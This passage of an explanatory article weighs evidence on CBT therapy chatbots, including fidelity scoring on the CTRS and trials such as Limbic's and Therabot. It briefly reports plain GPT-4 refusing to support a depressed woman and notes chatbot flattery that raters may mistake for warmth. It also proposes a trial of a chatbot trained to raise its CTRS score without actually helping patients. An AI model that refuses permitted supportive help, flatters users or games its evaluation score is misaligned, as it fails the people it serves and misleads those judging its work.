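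This argument holds only where researchers know which part of a therapy is essential. For depression they mostly don't, and a manual that requires the thought record may be requiring a step that patients don't need.

### What the preference costs, by condition

For phobias, OCD, PTSD and insomnia, a preference for protocols probably helps patients, as long as the protocol contains the technique that works. Most anxiety apps don't meet that condition because they leave out exposure. A user with a phobia of dogs who only fills in thought records is following a rigid protocol but not getting much benefit from it. Critics of automation are right about these apps, but the remedy is a more demanding protocol that includes exposure. The case for software is least certain for PTSD, because many patients drop out even when they have a therapist.

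Eating disorders probably belong with this group too. CBT's lead of 0.31 is moderate, and the trials agreed with one another unusually well.

For mild and moderate depression, favoring therapies that follow a manual makes little difference, because CBT, interpersonal therapy and a well-taught form of counseling all get similar results, at least when trained people deliver them. In severe depression, CBT may have an advantage that appears months later. In the English records, however, CBT did better only among patients who stayed beyond five or six sessions, and many people quit unguided programs sooner than that.

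Protocols seem most likely to disadvantage patients with long-standing and complicated problems. In one of the meta-analyses collected by Cuijpers and colleagues, which covered chronic depression and anxiety, eating disorders and personality disorders, long-term psychodynamic therapy did better than other therapies, with an effect size of 0.54 (0.26 to 0.83). This result comes from only ten comparisons, and the extra time may explain it, since long-term therapy usually involves many more sessions. But even if it does, a market full of eight-week programs offers these patients no equivalent.

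Peter doesn't fit any of these groups well. He is sad three months after his brother's death, and he may not have a disorder. Trials recruit people by diagnosis, and PRaCTICED turned away anyone who strongly preferred one treatment, so he can't use the averages or the best single trial to decide whether to keep the app or the counselor. If he finds that he wants to talk about the argument and the app keeps asking for evidence, these trials give him no good reason to persist with the app.

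## Whether a high score on a therapy checklist predicts recovery

Developers can't wait months to see whether patients recover, so many have their chatbots' sessions scored for fidelity instead, often on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS). At least one chatbot has scored higher on it than licensed therapists, but decades of research on human therapists have found little sign that the scale measures something that helps patients.

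### What the CTRS measures

A rater listens to a recording of a whole session, or reads the transcript, and scores each of the 11 items from 0 (poor) to 6 (excellent). The first six items cover general skills and the other five cover CBT. The last column of the table shows invented scores that a strict rater might give Peter's hour with the counselor.

| Item | What the rater looks for | Counselor |
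|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Therapist and patient agree on what to cover, then cover it | 0 |
| Feedback | The therapist checks how the patient is taking the session | 3 |
| Understanding | The therapist grasps what the patient feels and means | 6 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | Warmth, confidence, sincerity | 6 |
| Collaboration | The two work as a team | 4 |
| Pacing | The therapist uses the time well | 3 |
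| Guided discovery | Questions lead patients to their own conclusions | 4 |
| Key thoughts or behaviors | The session concentrates on the ones that matter most | 2 |
| Strategy for change | The therapist has a coherent plan | 1 |
| CBT techniques | The therapist applies them skillfully | 0 |
| Homework | The therapist reviews the last task and sets a new one | 0 |

The counselor's total is 29, well below 40, the usual threshold for competence. The score is fair, because the scale is meant to measure whether a session was good CBT, and hers wasn't CBT. It becomes a problem when a developer treats the score as a measure of good therapy in general.

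Two sessions can also reach 40 in different ways. A therapist who gets 5 on each of the six general items and 2 on each of the five CBT items scores 30 + 10 = 40. So does one who gets 3 on each general item and a total of 22 on the CBT items, for 18 + 22 = 40. Researchers adopted the 40-point threshold to decide who was competent to treat patients in trials, and did not derive it from patients' recoveries.

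Trained people have traditionally done the scoring, although Flemotomos, Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *Automated quality assessment of cognitive behavioral therapy sessions*, were automating it before the current chatbots existed. None of the form's 11 items covers the patient's opinion or the handling of a risk of suicide. Raters are also told to judge the strategy and the techniques without regard to whether the patient changed. That is sensible, since good treatment sometimes fails, but it means that a high score is a reason to expect recovery only if fidelity helps bring it about.

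### The Limbic trial

The chatbot that outscored therapists comes from Limbic, the company whose tools Kaiser Permanente was evaluating when its staff went on strike. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance* (2026), a paper in the journal *Nature Medicine*, Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues randomly assigned each of 227 people to live therapy sessions by text with a licensed CBT therapist, a plain language model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), or one of the same models with Limbic's "cognitive layer" added.

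Emora Health's *An AI Outperformed Human Therapists in a Clinical Trial*, a commentary from a company that provides mental health care for children, explains what the layer does:

1. it checks the patient's message for emotions, safety risks and clinical patterns;
2. it revises the model's draft reply before the patient sees it;
3. it takes the session through fixed stages, from setting an agenda to closing.

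Twenty-two clinicians scored the transcripts without knowing who or what had led each session. Sessions with the layer scored 43% higher on the CTRS than sessions with plain models, and also scored higher than the therapists' sessions. For example, a plain model that scored 30 would score about 43 with the layer, which is above the threshold.

Random assignment and blind scoring make this good evidence that the layer raises CTRS scores. Scores probably rose partly because the scale gives points for an agenda and sensible pacing, and the layer leads every session through stages that provide both. But the clinicians also rated the layer's sessions higher on empathy and on avoiding harm, so the agenda and pacing can't explain the whole rise.

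The comparison with therapists is weaker. According to Emora Health, the human group consisted of six therapists and 26 sessions. The therapists had to type, which most don't do in their usual work. Limbic says in its press release, *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, that 74.3% of the AI sessions scored higher than the top 10% of human sessions. The top 10% of 26 sessions is two or three, so one more outstanding session could have moved the cutoff. Participants also rated the chatbot's therapeutic alliance about as highly as the therapists', but with so few human sessions, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

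Limbic's researchers led the study, and the company sells the system they tested. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the flattering results, but nobody outside the company has repeated the trial yet.

### Recovery among Limbic's users

The trial measured the quality of single sessions, so it can't show whether anyone got better. To study recovery, Rollwage and colleagues analyzed 19,674 conversations from 8,920 people who used Limbic's app in ordinary life. Over about ten weeks, 52% of the users with the most exposure to the layer recovered, compared with 33% of those with less.

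If the layer caused the whole gap, it would add 19 recoveries per 100 users to an app that already had a language model. That is suspiciously large for one component of an app. In the PRaCTICED trial, which compared two complete treatments, CBT's lead over counseling after 12 months was about 11 per 100.

Users were not randomly assigned different amounts of exposure to the layer. The app is meant for people to use in their own way, and the layer does little while a user chats freely and most during structured sessions. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, an earlier trial of the same app, describes both an open conversation called "Let's Chat" and guided sessions in which users explore a problem and get suggestions for exercises. If Peter spent his evenings chatting about his brother, he would get little exposure, while someone who worked through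 a guided session every few days would get a lot. Those two users probably differ in energy and motivation, and perhaps in how depressed they were at the start.

Differences like these could produce the entire gap. Suppose that the layer has no effect on recovery, that 60% of motivated users recover and that 24% of the others do. If motivated users make up three-quarters of the high-exposure group and one-quarter of the low-exposure group, the recovery rates are

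high exposure: 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 24% = 51%

low exposure: 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 24% = 33%.

Limbic's unrounded figures are 51.7% and 32.8%.

Improvement could also lead people to do more guided sessions, since those whose depression is lifting find it easier to sit through a structured exercise. Some users were patients of the English talking-therapy service who were also seeing a human therapist, while the rest had downloaded a public app in North America. If the patients with therapists were more likely to do guided sessions, the therapists may have caused some of the improvement.

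The layer may still be useful. Comparing people who used the app equally often would remove some of the bias, but people who send the same number of messages can still differ in how much they want to change. Limbic could get a much better answer by switching the layer off for a random half of its new users, provided the safety checks stayed on for everyone.

### Where chatbots gain and lose points

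*Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* (Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues, 2026) found that a CBT chatbot did well on the personal half of the scale and badly on the technical half, the opposite of what critics of automation would expect. In the study, 65 university students with mild or moderate distress, such as perfectionism or a fear of presentations, each had one 30-minute session with the chatbot. A second model tracked the time and the conversation, and prompted the chatbot to move from getting acquainted to working out the problem, then to trying a technique and finishing. Trained graduate students scored the transcripts. For comparison, the researchers pooled earlier studies that had used the same scale on human therapists.

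The chatbot did better than the therapists on general skills such as empathy and collaboration. It did worse on the CBT items, according to Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, a news report that includes an interview with Herbener. The chatbot had trouble identifying students' key beliefs, leading them to their own insights and fitting its techniques to the person. The second model could ensure that the chatbot reached the technique stage on time, but not that it chose a good technique.

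Overall, the chatbot averaged 38.1 points and the therapists 40.3. The chatbot fell short of 40 in 35 of its 65 sessions, or 54%. The 2.2-point difference in averages corresponds to an effect size of about 0.30, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 7.4 points. If the therapists' scores followed a bell curve with that spread, about 48% of their sessions would also have fallen short of 40.

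The chatbot's deficit also depends on which studies of human therapists it is compared with. The difference was 0.08 and not significant against the six high-quality studies, and the chatbot was ahead by 0.52 against the five medium-quality ones. The comparison covered 17 studies, so the therapists' overall lead must come from the remaining six, presumably the weakest, where they scored far higher than the chatbot. Either lenient raters or unusually good therapists would produce that pattern.

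The comparison is also indirect because the therapists in the earlier studies treated different people with different problems. The chatbot's raters knew they were scoring a machine, and they had to judge warmth from text using a form designed for recordings. Herbener also told Dolan that a proper test of chatbots may need new measures for faults typical of language models, such as affirming whatever the user believes. The CTRS has no item for flattery, and a rater could easily mistake some of it for warmth.

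An earlier comparison favored the human by a wide margin. Acevedo, Aneja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT-3.5*, asked 75 mental health professionals and trainees to score two transcripts on the CTRS. As Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025) describes it, a psychiatrist with experience in CBT had led one of the sessions and ChatGPT-3.5 the other, both by text and with someone playing the patient. The raters didn't know that AI was involved. These percentages of raters gave the highest score:

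| Item | Psychiatrist | ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 52% | 28% |
| Feedback | 29% | 9% |
| Guided discovery | 24% | 12% |

The psychiatrist also did better than ChatGPT on understanding the patient, one of the general skills (36% against 19%). Raters found ChatGPT's empathy generic, and one complained that ChatGPT offered plenty of mindfulness exercises without explaining how the patient could fit them into daily life.

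All 75 raters judged the same two sessions. Having more raters makes the scores for those two transcripts more precise, but it gives no information about any others. The figures from Herbener and colleagues imply a spread of 7.4 points, so two sessions picked at random from the same group of therapists would typically differ by about 8 points. The raters were also not very experienced. Gratzer points out that 72% were students and 3% were psychiatrists. ChatGPT-3.5 was already an old model when the study came out.

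Clinicians rate single replies from language models and therapists about equally. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026), 54 experienced clinicians judged answers to five invented patients in an internet CBT program. Psychologists wrote half of the answers, and Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, wrote the rest with a summary of the program in its prompt. On a scale from 1 to 5, both averaged 4.13 for following the protocol. The model scored higher on empathy (4.31 against 4.08), but some clinicians commented that its replies were generic and at times too empathetic. When raters score only whether a reply is empathetic, it earns points even for empathy they consider excessive.

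### Fidelity and outcome in human therapy

Christian Webb, Robert DeRubeis and Jacques Barber pooled studies of human therapists in 2010 and found that recovery had an average correlation near zero with both adherence to the treatment and competence in delivering it. Depression may be a partial exception. *The D\*Phase-study*, the published plan for a large therapy trial, summarizes research in which more competent therapists got modestly better results with depressed patients, with a weaker trend for adherence.

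Results for adherence are similar in younger patients. Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019), in *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis*, found a statistically significant but tiny link between adherence and outcomes in therapy for children and adolescents. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* gives the figure as 0.096, but calls it a *d* in one sentence and a correlation in the next. Either way, the link is small. It would account for 0.9% of the variation in outcomes if the figure is a correlation, and about 0.2% if it is a *d*.

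*Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* tested for this link in two ordinary clinics in Stockholm, where 29 therapists treated 85 patients for depression or anxiety. The patients improved a great deal, by 0.80 to 1.36 standard deviations depending on the measure, but neither adherence nor competence was associated with how much they improved. To measure competence, the researchers had every therapist treat the same "standardized patient" in a role-play and scored it on a revised version of the CTRS, so no therapist could score badly just for having a difficult patient. But the study was small. With a separate competence score for each of the 85 patients, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Because patients with the same therapist shared one score, the study could have missed an even stronger correlation.

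The relationship between competence and recovery may also not follow a straight line. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* describes a study by Branson and colleagues that found no steady rise in recovery with competence, although the most competent 10% of therapists had the best results and the least competent 10% the worst. If competence matters mainly at the extremes, raising a chatbot's score from 20 points to 40 could help patients, while raising it from 40 to 50 could make almost no difference. A developer who sees only the scores would still value the second improvement about half as much as the first.

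The most encouraging evidence comes from Michael Ewbank and colleagues (2020), who used a language-processing model to label what was said in a very large number of internet CBT sessions. According to the summary in *Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy*, patients were more likely to improve when more of the session was devoted to cognitive and behavioral techniques. Some talk unrelated to treatment, such as a friendly greeting, can be useful, but too much of it was associated with worse results.

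This finding is more compatible with the others than it seems. Ewbank and colleagues measured the amount of CBT, which is closer to adherence than to skill, and they had enough sessions to detect effects that a study of 85 patients would miss. They also couldn't control who got more CBT. If a patient arrives in tears because she has lost her job, a decent therapist will put the thought record aside. The patient may then recover more slowly because of the job loss, and less technique will appear alongside less improvement in the data.

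### How a real effect could stay hidden

A correlation near zero doesn't prove that fidelity is worthless. One reason is that therapists in trials are too much alike. Researchers select them, train them from the same manual, supervise them and often exclude anyone who scores below 40. Suppose that across all therapists, CTRS scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.30 with recovery, while the therapists in a trial have a standard deviation of only 4. If *u* is the ratio of the two spreads, here 0.4, the correlation in the trial will be about

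r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²) = 0.12 / 0.96 ≈ 0.125.

When a trial includes only therapists with similar fidelity scores, the link between fidelity and outcomes tends to look weaker than it is among all therapists. Statisticians call this restriction of range. For example, fidelity might account for 9% of the variation in outcomes among all therapists but less than 2% in such a trial, which would need about 500 patients to detect the link reliably. Most studies of fidelity have had far fewer.

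Therapists also respond to their patients, which can hide the effect completely. In the following invented example, every patient is 10 percentage points more likely to recover if the therapist scores 45 instead of 35:

| Patients | Recover if the therapist scores 35 | Recover if the therapist scores 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to treat | 60% | 70% |
| Harder to treat | 40% | 50% |

Suppose therapists relax with easier patients and score 35 on the checklist, but prepare thoroughly and stay close to the manual with harder patients and score 45. A researcher would then see 60% of patients recover at the lower score and 50% at the higher one, and might conclude that following the manual does harm.

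If therapists instead abandon the manual when treatment goes badly, as with the patient who lost her job, fidelity looks more useful than it is. Both reactions are plausible, and a researcher who has only the scores and outcomes can't tell which is more common. The role-play in the Stockholm study avoids both biases, but it measures what therapists can do with an actor rather than what they did with their patients.

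Errors in the scores weaken the correlation further. Researchers often rate one or two sessions of a 15-session treatment, and raters disagree with one another. If 60% of the variation in scores reflected real differences in fidelity, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.30 × √0.6, or about 0.23.

These problems explain how researchers could have missed an effect, but they are not evidence that one exists. The best reasons to suspect one are the modest results for depression and the poor outcomes of the least competent therapists. Those findings would justify keeping bad CBT away from patients, but they don't come close to showing that a chatbot that scores 50 points will help more people than a therapist who scores 42. In *AI Agents Are Coming*, Schuster, Plessen and colleagues (2026) similarly separate what an AI system can technically do from how well it works, and warn that even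 high fidelity would not guarantee a fully effective treatment.

### A trial of the score itself

This question is much easier to study with chatbots than with therapists. Researchers can't randomly assign therapists to deliver worse therapy, but a developer can build several versions of a chatbot, keep each one the same for every patient, and make their scores differ by more than they do in trials with trained therapists. In the Limbic trial, adding one component changed the same model's score by 43%. Developers can also change the model itself. Tahir (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Open-Weight Language Models to Deliver Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, trained three small models on synthetic CBT sessions and compared them with the ordinary versions on a modified CTRS, though only with simulated patients.

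Studies with real patients are not much harder to arrange. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) reports on an internet CBT program for social anxiety in which participants got written feedback from either a therapist or an AI. Participants expected to improve more with a therapist, but their anxiety fell almost as much with the AI. The researchers compared symptoms instead of having experts grade the feedback, and settling the argument over the CTRS requires this kind of comparison.

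A good trial would vary the two halves of the scale separately, since a single total can hide which half helps. Researchers could build four versions of one chatbot, with these target scores:

| | Weak CBT technique (2 per item) | Strong CBT technique (5 per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory general skills (3 per item) | 18 + 10 = 28 | 18 + 25 = 43 |
| Very good general skills (5 per item) | 30 + 10 = 40 | 30 + 25 = 55 |

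The researchers would randomly assign people with mild or moderate depression to the four versions, with the same safety checks and on-call clinicians for everyone. With 200 people per version, they could compare 400 people who got strong technique with 400 who got weak technique, and use the same 800 people for the comparison of general skills. That is enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. They would include everyone assigned in the analysis, even people who quit. They would measure depression after eight weeks and again after a year, because CBT's advantage in PRaCTICED appeared only at 12 months. They would also add a questionnaire on general well-being that doesn't mirror what CBT teaches.

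If strong technique led to more recoveries, developers would have a good reason to train for it, and the critics' complaint about the scale would be much weaker for depression. If only the general skills mattered, a company that chose by total CTRS score would sometimes pick the wrong product, because the version with 43 points would help fewer people than the one with 40. If neither mattered, even the gap between 28 and 55 points would be almost no help in deciding which chatbot to offer Peter.

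A fifth group could test what happens when developers use the score as a reward in training. The researchers would build a second chatbot that also scored 55. They would train it directly on the CTRS, whereas clinicians shaped the first one by correcting its sessions without looking at the scale. If fewer people recovered with the second chatbot, training on the scale would have raised its score without providing the help that the score is supposed to measure.

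## Whether structure helps when a machine delivers the therapy

Structure could matter more for software than for people, because a chatbot without a script may lack the training, judgment and memory of last week's session that a counselor has even without a manual. It could also matter less, if a language model has learned enough about therapy from its training data to manage without a script. Trials with human therapists can't settle this, and "structure" means different things in the few trials of chatbots. Some researchers varied the exercises, others varied the order of the conversation, and in one trial the main difference was whether the model had any instructions.

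### What Therabot's results leave open

The best-known trial of a therapy chatbot had good results but can't show whether structure produced them. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, which Jacobson's lab has been developing since 2019, on 210 adults. All had major depression, generalized anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). The researchers gave 106 people unlimited use of Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Therabot runs on a language model trained on therapy dialogues that experts selected. It draws on newer forms of CBT, which add mindfulness and acceptance to the older techniques.

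After four weeks, scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire had fallen by 6.1 points among people using Therabot and by 2.6 among those on the waiting list, according to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. Therabot users also improved more on anxiety (effect size 0.84) and worries about weight (0.82). These are large effects, and very few people dropped out.

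So the package helped, but it had many parts. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) quotes Heinz and colleagues, who wanted a chatbot that combined evidence-based techniques with the "nonspecific factors" that contribute to therapy. They credit its success to the therapies it draws on, its availability at any hour, and its natural, open-ended conversation. People on the waiting list had none of these, and they had no daily prompt to open an app or staff reading their conversations. Trained staff checked every reply after Therabot sent it, stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and corrected 13 inappropriate replies. If Peter had joined the trial and felt better, the cause might have been a CBT exercise, a conversation at three in the morning, or a daily message asking how he was.

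Therabot's lead of 3.5 points over a waiting list is close to the 3.3 points that Karyotaki and colleagues found for guided web-based CBT, which consists mostly of fixed lessons. The comparison is loose because the patients differed, but it doesn't suggest that open conversation is much more effective than lessons with a human guide.

To isolate the effect of CBT, researchers would need a third group with the same language model, daily prompts and staff, but no CBT. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, which houses Jacobson's lab, also says future studies should include an active comparison.

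### Chatbots with and without a therapy

The trial closest to this design tested a different therapy. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) compared three groups of adults, 147 in total. One group used ChatMind, an app based on solution-focused brief therapy, in which clients describe what they want to change and look for a small step toward it. Another talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, as if it were a therapy chatbot. Both groups were supposed to have nine sessions in three weeks, while the third got nothing.

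Kuta writes that the developers' therapy was "selected for its strong fit with chatbot delivery", since it is brief, structured and goal-directed. Critics complain about this kind of selection, although here it favored a therapy other than CBT.

Both chatbots reduced depression compared with no treatment, ChatMind by 0.47 standard deviations and ChatGPT by 0.44. In the direct comparison, ChatMind was ahead by 0.03, with a 95% interval from 0.46 in favor of ChatMind to 0.39 in favor of ChatGPT. But Kuta had planned the sample size to detect a difference of 1.24, which is larger than the usual effect of CBT against a waiting list. Detecting an advantage of 0.2 would require about 400 people in each group.

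Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. Kuta suggests that the structured format and the promo code needed to get into the app may have put people off. The app logged the sessions that ChatMind users started, while ChatGPT users confirmed each week that they had done theirs, so some of the gap may come from over-reporting. ChatGPT may well have suggested CBT exercises too, in which case the "unstructured" group also got some structure.

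Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression*, found a much larger difference between two chatbots, neither of which followed a protocol. They randomly assigned 60 women in Afghanistan to plain GPT-4, to GPT-4 with instructions to be a supportive listener, or to a waiting list. The instructions asked for simple, empathetic language and told the model not to judge the women's choices or prompt them to recall traumatic memories. Women in the two chatbot groups had a single one-hour chat. The researchers measured anxiety and depression on a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 42, where higher is worse:

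| Group (20 women each) | Before | One week after the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive listener | 19.65 | 17.05 |
| Plain GPT-4 | 17.35 | 20.50 |
| Waiting list | 18.55 | 20.20 |

The women in the listener group improved by 1.10 standard deviations more than those in the plain GPT-4 group. That estimate is probably too high, because the listener group started out worst and the plain GPT-4 group best, and such differences tend to shrink on their own. Comparing only the final scores gives a difference of about 0.68 standard deviations.

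The paper's examples suggest why plain GPT-4 did so badly. When a woman said she was feeling depressed, it replied that it was "unable to provide the help that you need" and suggested a professional or someone she trusted. The listener also recommended a professional, but it offered to keep her company in the meantime. So the experiment mostly compared a model that listened with one that declined to help. It still shows that short instructions can matter a great deal, and these were closer to Carl Rogers's approach than to a CBT manual.

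In 2023, Laura Eltahawy and colleagues published a two-week trial comparing Woebot, which follows a CBT decision tree, with ELIZA, a Rogerian program from the 1960s. Two other groups used a journaling app called Daylio or read material about depression. Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, reports that symptoms improved on average but that the four groups did not differ. ELIZA users improved significantly on all four measures and Woebot users only on anxiety.

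The trial can't support the headline claim. The researchers recruited 120 students but could analyze only 65, with 18 each in the Woebot and ELIZA groups. Two groups can also improve by nearly the same amount while only one improvement passes the threshold for statistical significance. The only fair test is to compare the groups directly, and that comparison showed no significant difference.

One trial did favor the CBT chatbot. *Mental Health Chatbot for Young Adults With Depressive Symptoms* (2022) describes XiaoE, an unguided CBT program in the Chinese messaging app WeChat. After a week, students who had used XiaoE were less depressed than students who had used a general chatbot or read an e-book. But the general chatbot was Xiaoai, a phone assistant for everyday requests, which is a much weaker comparison than ChatGPT.

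### Fixed and flexible sequences

Two experiments varied whether a chatbot taught a therapy in a fixed order of steps, and changed the therapy itself less. Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Matters*, built three Farsi-speaking chatbots on GPT-4o. Two taught the Self-Attachment Technique, in which people imagine caring for their childhood selves. One of these moved users through 12 stages, with a separate prompt used to check whether they had said enough to move on. The other had the same instructions in one long prompt, with no enforced stages. The third chatbot had no therapy content.

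After eight days, the 66 participants rated the staged version as the most natural, at 3.96 out of 5, against 3.04 for the unstaged version and 3.21 for the unguided one. This is probably because the stages broke the conversation into smaller pieces, and few people want a long reply when they say they are sad. Replies averaged 230 characters in the staged version, 409 in the unstaged one and 635 in the unguided one.

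The staged version also had a long-term memory and picked exercises to suit the user, so its advantage can't be attributed to the stages alone. None of the other ratings differed significantly, and the unguided chatbot scored highest on empathy. The researchers didn't measure whether symptoms improved.

Bhattacharjee, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions*, got the opposite result for a fixed sequence, though from a different sort of comparison. They had 237 computer science students work on a stressful situation for a single session. The control group described it, picked out "thinking traps" and wrote a new thought, much as Peter does in his thought record. For the other group, a system called GUIDE put together an activity on the spot:

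1. it asked five questions about the situation;
2. it drafted three CBT activities and scored each against eight criteria;
3. it drafted three ways of presenting the winner, for example with audio or a timer, and scored those too.

Stress fell by 0.65 points on a five-point scale with GUIDE and by 0.35 with the fixed sequence, an effect size of 0.39. GUIDE's activities usually included some action, such as rehearsing a difficult conversation, and more than half used audio. Either feature could explain the result. So could novelty, because the students rated their stress right after the activity. They found GUIDE no more personalized than the fixed sequence, which is some evidence against personalization as the explanation.

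GUIDE is a mixed case in the argument about structure because it dropped the fixed order but kept to CBT and used a rubric to choose every activity. Bhattacharjee and colleagues noticed that without such guidance, language models kept proposing exercises in emotional reflection. The rubric and the examples in the prompt gave users more variety, whereas critics expect scoring to narrow what software offers.

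The size of these trials limits what any of them can show. For two groups of *n₁* and *n₂* people, the smallest difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is about

d = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

If nobody drops out, that gives:

| Comparison | People in each group | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Woebot or ELIZA | 18 and 18 | 0.93 |
| Supportive or plain GPT-4 | 20 and 20 | 0.89 |
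| Staged or unstaged chatbot | 22 and 23 | 0.84 |
| Solution-focused chatbot or ChatGPT | 44 and 60 | 0.56 |
| GUIDE or a fixed CBT sequence | 122 and 115 | 0.36 |

Serious therapies given by people usually differ in effect by 0.2 or less. If structured and unstructured chatbots differ by about as much, every trial in the table was too small to detect the difference reliably. The null results therefore don't rule out a small benefit from structure, but they make a very large one unlikely, at least compared with ChatGPT. No trial in the table supports a company's claim that its protocol makes its chatbot far more effective than a general assistant.

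### The same CBT in an app and in a workbook

*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* reports a larger trial, run by the company Limbic, that compared two ways of delivering nearly the same CBT material. Limbic recruited 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression and gave them either its app, Limbic Care, or a digital workbook for six weeks. Both offered the same lessons and exercises for low mood, worry or poor sleep. A language model talked app users through them, while the workbook presented them with text, pictures and boxes to fill in.

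App users spent an average of 61 minutes on the app over the six weeks, while workbook users spent 16 minutes on the workbook, though one in ten printed it out and may have spent more time on it than the researchers could track. Yet depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 2.67 points with the app and 2.68 with the workbook. Anxiety scores fell by 2.5 points with the app and 3.1 with the workbook, but the workbook group had started about a point higher.

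For depression, the 95% interval extends roughly 0.8 points on either side of the difference. That is narrow enough to rule out a large benefit from conversation, so this null result is more informative than those from the smaller trials.

The similar improvement in both groups of Limbic's trial has two possible explanations. The exercises may have helped, in which case a cheap PDF is about as good as a sophisticated chatbot. Or neither product did much, and people got better with time. The second possibility deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Sixteen minutes in six weeks is very little therapy, and the people on Therabot's waiting list improved by 2.63 points in four weeks with none. Therabot's patients were probably more severely depressed and so had more room to improve, but the waiting list's improvement is still close enough to that in Limbic's trial to take seriously.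 Limbic's trial had no untreated group, so it can't settle the question.

The researchers point out that people who spent more time on either product improved faster, though the improvement may have come first. Only the app included Let's Chat, an open conversation that follows person-centered principles. People who used Let's Chat more did not improve faster, while those who did more guided sessions had larger improvements in anxiety and daily functioning, though not in depression. But users chose which features to use, so the features themselves may not explain these differences.

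In other trials, chatbots seem to outperform reading material easily. Yuan and colleagues found that CBT chatbots had an average advantage for depression of 0.53 over books in five trials, but only 0.19 over waiting lists in three. The two sets of trials probably differed in other ways, such as their participants, because the figures would otherwise imply that reading a book is worse than doing nothing. The type of book also matters. Woebot's first trial used an e-book that informed people about depression, whereas Limbic's workbook gave them exercises to do, which makes it harder to outperform.

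### Testing the parts of digital CBT

If the exercises do the work, some of them may do more of it than others. Testing them one at a time would take many trials, so researchers use a factorial design, in which chance decides separately for each component whether a participant gets it. Suppose that 400 people use an app that can include thought records, activity planning, both or neither, with 100 people in each group. These are invented improvements on a depression questionnaire:

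| | Without activity planning | With activity planning |
|---|---|---|
| Without thought records | 2 points | 5 points |
| With thought records | 4 points | 5 points |

The main effect of thought records is the average improvement of everyone who got them, minus that of everyone who didn't:

(4 + 5) / 2 − (2 + 5) / 2 = 4.5 − 3.5 = 1 point.

The design is efficient because all 400 people count toward both this estimate and the estimate for activity planning. But the 1-point benefit of thought records is the average of a 2-point benefit for people who had nothing else and no benefit for people who were already planning activities.

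Edward Watkins and colleagues used this design in IMPROVE-2 (2023), a trial with 767 depressed adults in England. Everyone got internet CBT with a therapist's support and up to seven components, such as activity scheduling, relaxation, self-compassion and challenging negative thoughts. The researchers used 32 of the 128 possible combinations, chosen so that half the participants received each component. People improved considerably on average, but only absorption training, which teaches people to become immersed in what they are doing, had a significant main effect, and it was small. Thought challenging, the component most like Peter's thought record, made no clear difference.

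Toshi Furukawa and colleagues (2025) reported an apparently opposite result in RESiLIENT, a trial of a smartphone app in 3,936 Japanese adults whose symptoms were too mild for a depression diagnosis. The app taught one or two of five skills: behavioral activation, rethinking thoughts, problem solving, assertiveness and better sleep habits. Nine groups learned skills, while members of three comparison groups either waited, read general health information or just recorded their symptoms. After six weeks, all five skills had reduced depression more than any of the three comparisons, by 0.16 to 0.67 standard deviations.

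The two results are compatible because the trials measured different things. In IMPROVE-2, a typical participant who got thought challenging also got about three other components and a therapist, so the trial measured what one more component adds to an already substantial treatment. RESiLIENT measured what a skill does for people who would otherwise have had no CBT. In the invented table, the effect RESiLIENT measures is 2 points, and the effect IMPROVE-2 measures is closer to zero because most of its participants had something else to work with.

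With 767 people, IMPROVE-2 could reliably detect only main effects of about 0.2 or larger, so it would probably have missed an effect of 0.16, the smallest in RESiLIENT. Its participants were also more depressed than RESiLIENT's, and a skill that lifts a slightly low mood may do less for clinical depression.

RESiLIENT is the best evidence so far that CBT skills work when software teaches them, because it compared them with health information, which also gives people something to read and a reason to hope. It gives less support to the view that a particular skill is essential, since five rather different skills all worked, roughly as someone who accepts the Dodo bird verdict would predict. Neither trial included a bona fide alternative to CBT or tested whether the skills have to come in a set order. For a developer, the two trials together suggest teaching a few skills well and not worrying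 much if users skip the thought record.

### Whether people bond with chatbots

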